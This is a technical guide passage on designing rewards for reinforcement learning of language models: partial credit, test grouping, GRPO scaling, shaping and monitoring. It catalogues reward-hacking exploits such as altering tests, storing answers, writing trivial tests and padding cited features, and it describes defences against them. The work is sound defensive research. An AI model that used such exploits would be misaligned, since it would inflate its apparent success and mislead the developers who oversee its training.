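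A model that makes thousands of attempts can still pass some groups of tests by luck. If training samples 16 attempts that guess at random on a problem, the chance that one of them passes a given group of ten tests is about 1.6%. If the other fifteen earn no reward, that attempt gets a large advantage because it is the only success. Larger groups of tests reduce this risk. Reflection went further with its mathematics and science questions and removed those with yes-or-no answers, multiple choice or only a few plausible answers, on the grounds that they can teach a model to guess during its reasoning instead of working out the answer.

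Forišek points out that a minor bug can make a nearly correct program lose more points when tests are grouped. If every group contains an empty input, a program that mishandles only empty inputs earns nothing. The designer can reduce this harm by keeping unusual inputs of one kind in a single group, while still mixing the answers in every group.

### Grouping by subtask or by difficulty

The modern IOI groups its tests by subtask. Each subtask is an easier version of the task, which might limit the input size or add a simplifying condition. According to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), each problem at the 2025 contest had between 2 and 12 subtasks. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) mentions a problem from the 2026 contest with 50. A program that passes a subtask has probably solved a complete, if simpler, problem, which is a better reason for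 credit than passing 30 assorted tests out of 100.

Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. A training reward should not copy this rule unless it also uses larger groups of tests, because there is nearly a 5% chance that at least one of 50 random guesses passes a group of ten yes-or-no tests.

*MiMo* (2025) adapted the contest idea to training. It grouped tests by difficulty, based on how often sampled programs passed each one. Under its strict scheme, a program earns a group's credit only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier ones. Under its soft scheme, a program earns an equal part of the group's credit for each test it passes, so its reward is a weighted share of the tests passed.

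The weighted reward that Li and colleagues tried resembles the soft scheme. They call it an approximation because *MiMo* left out some details. They did not test groups that must be passed as a whole, so their disappointing results don't count against that approach.

Sorting tests by pass rate can fail on tasks with few possible answers. If the sampled programs tend to print "no" when they can't solve the problem, the tests whose answer is "no" will have the highest pass rates and will all land in the easy group. A program that always prints "no" will then earn full credit for that group. A designer can catch and fix this by running a few worthless programs against each group, including one for every constant answer, and moving tests between groups until none of these programs passes a whole group.

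Forišek proposed another scheme that separates wrong answers from slow ones. A program must first pass all of about ten small tests, and then earns points only on 20 or more tests of various sizes. It may run out of time on a large input but must never print a wrong answer. This scheme would reward the grid program that ran out of time and give nothing to the buggy one, the opposite of what Li and colleagues wanted. It suits a designer who prefers a slow program to an incorrect one.

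Subtasks can also become separate training problems, each with its own all-or-nothing reward. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on contest problems that included subtasks, with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. A program written for an easy version is then compared only with other attempts at the same version, so a slow method can't be favored over a better attempt at the full problem. Supervised training raised the model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 48.5%. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the sparse all-or-nothing reward was partly responsible for the small gain, but they did not compare it with partial credit.

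Partial scores were also clearly useful to them after training, when they let the model submit programs, see its subtask scores and try again. Over five rounds, its average rose from 361 to 468 points out of 600. Using the same method, a larger system scored 535 on the 2026 problems, ahead of the best human contestant's 498. A partial score used as feedback doesn't change the model's weights, so a misleading one wastes some attempts but has no lasting effect on the model.

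### Exploits that pass every test

Grouping protects against programs that easily pass some tests, but not against those that pass all of them without solving the problem. The table compares six exploits on a problem with ten tests.

| Exploit | Share passed | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Print "yes" every time, when half the answers are "yes" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Store the answers to three tests shown in the problem statement | 0.30 | 0 |
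| Find all ten tests and store their answers | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the tests so that any program passes | 1 | 1 |
| Write ten easy tests and pass them | 1 | 1 |
| Use a shortcut that fails only on inputs outside the tests | 1 | 1 |

Only the first two are faults of partial credit. The other four also earn full marks under an all-or-nothing reward, so a designer who switches to one still has to defend against them.

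*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) catalogues 54 kinds of exploit in coding tasks. These include altered tests, stored answers, code that targets particular tests, tests that reach only part of the program, and changes to time limits.

The usual defence against stored answers is to hide the tests. Contest problems normally show a few examples, and the reward should exclude these because a program could earn credit by copying their answers. Fu and colleagues note that the visible examples are usually too few and too easy to reveal errors on unusual inputs. Even when their model's program passes all the visible tests, they ask the model to check it for errors, including answers copied from the examples.

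Scoring code by tests is more problematic when the model writes the tests itself. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model write ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem well, and the program's reward was the share of tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back.

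The researchers then trained each step only on its own reward, so that easy tests no longer led to reward in a later step. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't stop a model from copying the expected answers into its program, because that takes only one step. They had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in ordinary training. Where good tests already exist, scoring the program on those is simpler.

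An agent with access to a computer might also change the tests or the program that runs them. In some of Reflection's early tasks, the agent and the grader shared an environment. The company found that this setup was generally vulnerable to reward hacking, so it moved grading to a separate environment. For software repairs, only the agent's changes to the code go there, so tampering with the original machine doesn't affect the grade. Reflection also deleted later versions of the code from the agent's copy, since these contained the correct repair.

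Before training an agent on command-line tasks, Reflection ran two scripts five times each on every task. The script containing the reference solution had to earn 1 every time, and the script that did nothing had to earn 0. The second check would have caught the airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Reflection then gave another agent a list of known exploits, told it to get full marks without properly solving the task, and dropped every task on which it succeeded.

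Some incorrect programs pass almost any set of tests. Forišek gives the example of counting how often one text appears inside another. A fast program can compare short numerical fingerprints instead of the texts themselves. The program is technically incorrect because two different texts can have the same fingerprint, but this happens so rarely that the tests will almost certainly miss it. A test writer can't prepare an input that breaks the program without knowing how it computes the fingerprints.

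For software repairs, Reflection added a second check after the tests. A language model reads each passing solution along with the grading code, and any solution it identifies as an exploit gets no reward. Someone reading the code might notice the fingerprint shortcut or a table of stored answers that the tests missed.

Such judges miss many exploits. Deshpande and colleagues tested several on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained an exploit. The best, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 of 0.45 when judging sessions one at a time and 0.63 when judging several together. Another language model wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, so these figures may not apply to real training, and newer models may do better.

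Even with a fairly good judge, a model can earn more from an exploit than from an honest attempt. If the judge catches two thirds of exploits, one that always passes the tests still earns 0.33 on average, while an honest attempt at a problem the model solves one time in ten earns 0.10. Removing the tasks that allow exploits is therefore safer than relying on the judge. The comparison between single and grouped sessions also suggests showing the judge several solutions to each problem side by side, which needs no extra sampling because training already produces them.

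## Training with partial credit and watching for gaming

The scoring rules set how much credit each output earns, but the training algorithm determines how strongly that credit changes the model. Under GRPO, a credit of 0.1 can have the same effect as full credit. A designer therefore has to choose the reward and the algorithm together, then check during training that the model is improving at the task as well as at earning credit.

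### How group scaling changes a credit

Suppose one output in a group of eight earns some credit and the other seven earn nothing. The table shows the advantage of the output that scored.

| Credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| 0.1 | +2.65 | +0.0875 |
| 0.01 | +2.65 | +0.00875 |

The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the credit, so dividing by it cancels the credit's size. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation and gets 2.47.) Without the division, full credit has ten times the effect of a credit of 0.1.

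A small credit has a small effect only when the group also contains larger reward differences. If one output earns 1, another earns 0.1 and the other six earn 0, the advantages are +2.63, −0.11 and −0.42. Giving 0.1 for valid formatting is therefore harmless on inputs that the model can already solve. On inputs where the model always fails, a well-formatted wrong answer may get as large an advantage as a lone correct answer would.

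*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that even a small extra reward can ruin training. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also earned a small reward for predicting what they would observe next, which could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. Under GRPO's usual scaling, every ALFWorld run that kept this reward collapsed. The agents settled into situations where they could predict everything, and their success rate fell to about zero.

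Making the extra reward ten times smaller didn't help. Training ended with a success rate of 1% or less at all three reward sizes Wang tried, and the advantages in groups without a success were about the same size each time. The next table shows what did help a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No extra reward | 49.5% |
| Extra reward | 1.0% |
| Extra reward, dropping groups with no success | 39.6% |
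| Extra reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No extra reward, without the division | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the extra reward didn't improve the result under either kind of scaling. Each figure comes from one run, so the differences of two or three points mean little.

Removing the division can also do harm. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for format and one between −3 and 3 for correctness. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 5% to 76%. Without the division, that share was 0% in the final test, though accuracy was only slightly lower (29.3%, against 30.2%). The format reward was probably too small to matter next to correctness unless the algorithm amplified it. The amplification that misled Wang's agents was useful here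 because the designers wanted valid formatting.

### Scaling each component separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, scales each component of the reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}_k}{\operatorname{std}_k}$$

Here *r*ᵢ,ₖ is output *i*'s reward for component *k*, and *w*ₖ is the component's weight. A second step rescales the results across the whole batch, so adding components doesn't enlarge the updates. In the tool-calling experiment, this gave the best accuracy (32.8%) and the best format score (80.7%), averaged over five runs.

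GDPO preserves differences that are lost in a single total. With two outputs and two all-or-nothing components, GRPO gives the better output the same advantage whether it wins on one component or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for winning on both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, adds that GRPO can't distinguish outputs with equal weighted sums, even if their strengths differ. *Decomposer* (2026) describes the same method as GDPO for a model that turns symbolic music into programs. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps a shared denominator but bases part of it on the correlations between components, so that a component with a large range can't dominate.

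Because GDPO scales each component separately, a component's range no longer affects its importance. If a designer awards up to 0.1 for format and 0.9 for contents but leaves the weights equal, both count the same, so the designer has to set priorities through the weights. Separate scaling still amplifies small differences within a component. When Wang scaled the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution, training no longer collapsed, but two runs reached success rates of only 31% and 42%.

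Changing the weights may have little effect if one component of the reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

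Giving the length reward only when the answer was right worked better. With separate scaling, this raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for a record would be to reward form or brevity only when the contents reach a minimum score.

### Getting stuck on middling outputs

Even without scaling, credit for a half-right output can also delay learning the correct one. In an example from an earlier section, a shortcut's weight grew almost a hundred times faster than the correct output's because the shortcut was much more likely at the start.

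Shang and colleagues work out that the correct output then loses probability as the middling one gains it, because the correct output's weight grows more slowly. This continues until the middling output is almost certain and the updates have almost vanished, so the model has to learn to produce the correct output from a lower probability than it started with.

If the correct output starts with probability *p*, escaping the middling output takes time at least proportional to *p*^(−14/13). If the middling output had earned the lowest possible reward, reaching the correct one would have taken time at most proportional to 1/*p*. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as *p* shrinks, but it grows slowly. Making the correct output a million times rarer raises it less than threefold. Real delays may be much longer than this bound, but the proof alone doesn't show that partial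 credit makes training many times slower.

The analysis also suggests that giving a constant record some credit is harmless if the record scores below the untrained model's average on most inputs. An output generally gains probability only if it earns more than the model's current average on that input, so the constant record should become less likely on those inputs.

Giving a near miss no credit can be worse than giving it some. If two outputs share many features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that when the near miss and the correct output are similar enough, giving the near miss the minimum reward can stop the model from ever learning to produce the correct output, while giving it some credit lets the model learn to do so. This may apply to records that differ in one field, since discouraging a record with four of its five fields right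 also discourages those four correct values.

In the experiment with two instructions per response, described earlier, a model trained with partial credit could learn to follow only the easier instruction, whereas one trained with an all-or-nothing reward learned to follow both.

For example, suppose 60% of responses satisfy the easy instruction and 2% satisfy the hard one, independently. In a group of eight, partial credit almost always gives a signal about the easy instruction, but only 15% of groups contain a response that satisfies the hard one. Once every response satisfies the easy instruction, all the responses in most groups score 0.5, so those groups give no signal. If the model's responses have also become more uniform, it may rarely satisfy the hard instruction again. An all-or-nothing reward gives a signal in only 9% of groups at the start, but each signal reinforces satisfying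 both instructions together.

The result reversed on some equally lopsided pairs, so starting rates alone aren't enough to choose between the rewards. A short trial run with each is probably worthwhile.

### Choosing a reward and deciding when to switch

The first thing to measure is how often the untrained model gets a whole record right. The table applies the formula from the first section to groups of 16.

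| Fully correct outputs | Groups with both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |

When 5% or more of samples succeed completely, an all-or-nothing reward gives plenty of signal and leaves less room for gaming than partial credit. At 0.1%, an all-or-nothing reward wastes almost all of the sampling, so partial credit is the better start, and the designer can switch once complete successes are common enough. Between these rates, larger groups are an alternative to partial credit.

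The clearest evidence for starting with partial credit comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, which used a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Over the first 180 steps, exact match was the worst of the three rewards with each of three random seeds. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last all three times with probability 1/27. But in the longest run, the exact-match model's best score rose from 0.249 by step 180 to 0.318 by step 310, slightly above that of one of the other two models. Exact match may therefore have slowed early learning more than it limited the final score. The groups also contained only five outputs, which makes empty groups more common.

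By contrast, the switch that Li and colleagues tried on code brought no clear gain, but their model could already solve most of its training problems. Neither study tried a switch on a model that almost never succeeds, where it should help most.

If the designer does switch, fading the credit out is a poor way to do it under GRPO. In any group where nothing else varies, a credit cut to a tenth of its size has the same effect as the full credit. Wang saw this when slowly reducing the prediction reward to zero. The agent's performance began to collapse when the reward had shrunk by only a third, and it did not recover during about 30 final steps with almost no extra reward. A faster schedule, which removed the reward while the agent was still improving, ended at 40.1%, below the 49.5% from training without the extra reward. This shows that early removal avoids the harm, but not that temporary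 credit helps.

A designer can also keep a small partial credit permanently. If a perfect record earns 1 and any other earns at most 0.1, partial credit has its full effect under GRPO in groups without a perfect record and almost none in groups with one, as the advantages of +2.63, −0.11 and −0.42 showed. But the model may still settle on half-right answers for inputs it never solves, so the designer has to watch those inputs separately.

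### Why potential-based shaping gives little help

Ideally, a designer could add signal without changing which outputs are best. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, guarantees this under certain conditions. The designer gives each unfinished state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a measure of progress, and pays the change in potential at every step:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

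Adding up the steps cancels the intermediate potentials, leaving the original reward plus the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always zero, the total changes only by the starting potential, which is the same for every attempt at one input. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, the average shaped reward differs from the average task reward by a constant, so the same policies remain best. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that this guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training.

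Suppose a model writes the Helmand record from the first section one field at a time, and the potential is the share of the five fields that are right so far. The model gets 0.2 for the province, 0.2 for the event type, nothing for the next two fields and 0.2 for the number captured. The last step then deducts 0.6 to bring the final potential to zero, so the total is 0, the same as under an all-or-nothing reward. When GRPO scores a finished record once, it uses only this total, so the model still learns nothing from a group without a perfect record.

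Leaving out the deduction restores the signal, but the record then earns its usual 0.60 and the guarantee no longer holds. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) deliberately makes this trade, letting failed attempts keep their final potential as partial credit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a bonus given only once for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score higher.

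Shaping has more to offer when the algorithm credits each step separately, as one with a critic can. Even then, group scaling can defeat its purpose. Wang's prediction reward had the form of a change in potential, which is why it could alter an attempt's total by no more than 0.1. But the software scaled the individual steps of all the attempts together, and their small differences became large advantages. (The theorem didn't strictly apply anyway, because the potential scored the model's own predictions.)

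### Crediting each field to its own text

GRPO gives every token in a record the same advantage, so a wrong casualty count also lowers the advantage for a correct province. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-step method to reduce this problem for models that reason in text before writing a record.

1. Score each field separately and compute its advantage within the group.
2. Give the tokens of each field's value that field's advantage.
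3. For each sentence of reasoning, measure how much attention the model paid to it while writing each value. (Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each earlier token influences the current one.)
4. If one or more fields clearly stand out, give the sentence their advantage. Otherwise, give it the advantage of the whole record.

When several fields stand out, the method averages their advantages. If some advantages are positive and others negative, it uses the advantage of the field with the strongest attention instead.

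The main test used 7,200 products from the shopping site AliExpress. A 4-billion-parameter model had to predict each product's packaged weight and dimensions, and whether it could be folded. Errors for weight and dimensions are percentages.

| Training | Weight error | Dimensions error | Foldability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 22.5 | 89.6 |
| GDPO | 26.2 | 20.5 | 88.3 |
| GRPO + AnchorCredit | 25.1 | 19.7 | 91.3 |
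| GDPO + AnchorCredit | 25.0 | 19.7 | 91.9 |

These figures come from one training run per method. Over three runs each, AnchorCredit lowered the weight error from 28.4 to 26.1, which is less than half the improvement in the table. GDPO alone achieved most of the gain on the weight and dimensions fields, so part of the benefit may come from scaling the fields separately. On a test of tracking what a customer wants during a conversation, AnchorCredit raised the share of fully correct records from 75.3% to 81.3%.

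Most of the benefit came from crediting the reasoning. Crediting only the values left the weight error at 30.8, almost the same as with GRPO, while crediting only the reasoning reduced it to 25.3. The method may therefore do little for a model that writes records without reasoning first. It also needs an extra pass through the model, which took about 13% of each training step.

AnchorCredit doesn't make a reward harder to game. If a model guesses the most common province and happens to be right, the guess now gets its full advantage even when the rest of the record is wrong.

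### What happened with seven kinds of faulty checker

Designers usually have to infer gaming from indirect evidence, because they can't compute the true reward for every output. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true reward can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the request's target. The model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. Because the rules are known, a program can work out exactly which features were responsible and score the cited list with a version of F1.

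The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score and with seven kinds of faulty checker. All runs started from a model with a true score of 0.731. The table shows the true score on new rules after training, with two figures where there were two runs. The other columns describe the first run.

| Checker used for training | True score | Checker's own score | Features cited, start → end |
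|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619 | 5.0 → 3.3 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961 | 6.2 → 4.2 |
| Language model extracts the features | 0.865 | 1.000 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | 0.814 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.641 | 0.456 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
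| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 1.000 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 1.000 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Checks only that the features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The model gamed the last two checkers by listing surplus features, which neither checker penalises. In one answer it cited eight features when three settled the decision. The average after exact training was 0.871. The two runs with the sufficiency checker finished 0.20 and 0.23 below that, and the run with the recall checker finished 0.18 below. All three runs left the model worse than before training.

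Random errors at 15% did about as much harm, but they were easier to notice because the checker's score was low, while the gamed checkers reported nearly perfect scores. With the checker that scored only the decision, almost every output earned full marks from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. The checker with a missing rule scored answers far too low but ranked them almost correctly, and training with it worked as well as with the exact score.

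Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test in ten more runs, using different software and two models. The checker lowered the true score in every run, clearly in seven of them, but only by 0.02 to 0.10. They couldn't explain why the drop was smaller than in the earlier test. For one model, the drop grew from 0.02 to 0.09 when training started from a more capable version. A pilot run with a weak model may therefore miss gaming that appears later with a stronger one.

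The padding would have been easy to miss by looking at answer length or F1. Answers became shorter even as they cited more features, falling from 65 words to 57 in the first sufficiency run. On real access policies, the padding model had the highest F1 of the versions compared (0.779). It cited nearly every feature, giving a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. These policies have at most ten features each, and listing everything earns a high F1 when there are few candidates.

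### What to monitor

A designer should hold out from training a set of inputs with carefully checked reference answers. Every 10 or 20 training steps, the current model answers these inputs and a program records the measures below. The main measure is a strict score, such as the share of records with every field right. This score must not depend on the training reward's lenient rules.

| Measure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
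|---|---|---|
| Strict score | Flat or falling while the reward rises | Some form of gaming, or credit for things that don't matter |
| Items per list | Rises well above the reference average | Listing every candidate |
| Precision and recall, separately | Recall rises while precision falls | Listing every candidate |
| Repeated or nearly repeated items | Rise | Collecting credit twice for one item |
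| Blanks where the reference has a value | Rise | Avoiding answers |
| Values where the reference is blank | Rise | Inventing answers |
| Most frequent value in each field | Becomes more common than in the references | Constant record |
| Output length, average and longest | Rises | Padding, or copying the input |
| Groups with no fully correct output | Become more common | Settling on middling outputs |

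The most frequent values are especially useful to check in records. If the most common province appears in 20% of the references but the model writes it for 45% of the releases, the model is guessing. This may not show up in the overall reward, because other fields can improve at the same time.

Averages can hide early signs of trouble. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, the GRPO-trained model kept an almost perfect length reward, but its longest answers began to grow sharply after about 400 steps, and its accuracy started to decline around the same time. The share of outputs that hit the length limit is also worth recording. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, it closely tracked the share of attempts that gave no usable answer (a correlation of at least 0.98 in every run).

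Combining several measures can give earlier warning. Wang's rule raised an alarm when outputs had become less varied, the agent's predictions were at least 95% accurate and attempts ran to almost their full length. It detected three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, none of which had been used to set the thresholds, and raised at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. For records, a comparable sign would be one component reaching its maximum while outputs become less varied and the strict score stays flat.

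No list of measures covers a strategy that nobody has thought of, so someone also has to read the highest-scoring outputs, which training makes more likely. If 5% of them use some exploit, reading 60 gives about a 95% chance of seeing it. The sample should include outputs for inputs that the model usually fails, where a lone exploit gets the largest advantage, and outputs with a high reward but a low strict score.

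The designer should set the stopping rule before training begins. With 400 held-out records and a strict score near 50%, chance moves the score by about 2.5 points, so a single small drop means little. A reasonable rule is to stop when the score has stayed more than 5 points below its best value for two checks in a row, or as soon as a reader finds an exploit that is spreading. The designer should then keep the checkpoint with the best strict score and measure it on a second set of records, because picking the highest of many scores overstates the checkpoint's performance.

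Once the reward is fixed, training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the warning signs appeared. Wang tried to rescue collapsed agents by training them for 120 more steps, gradually removing the extra reward and changing the scaling, but none recovered.
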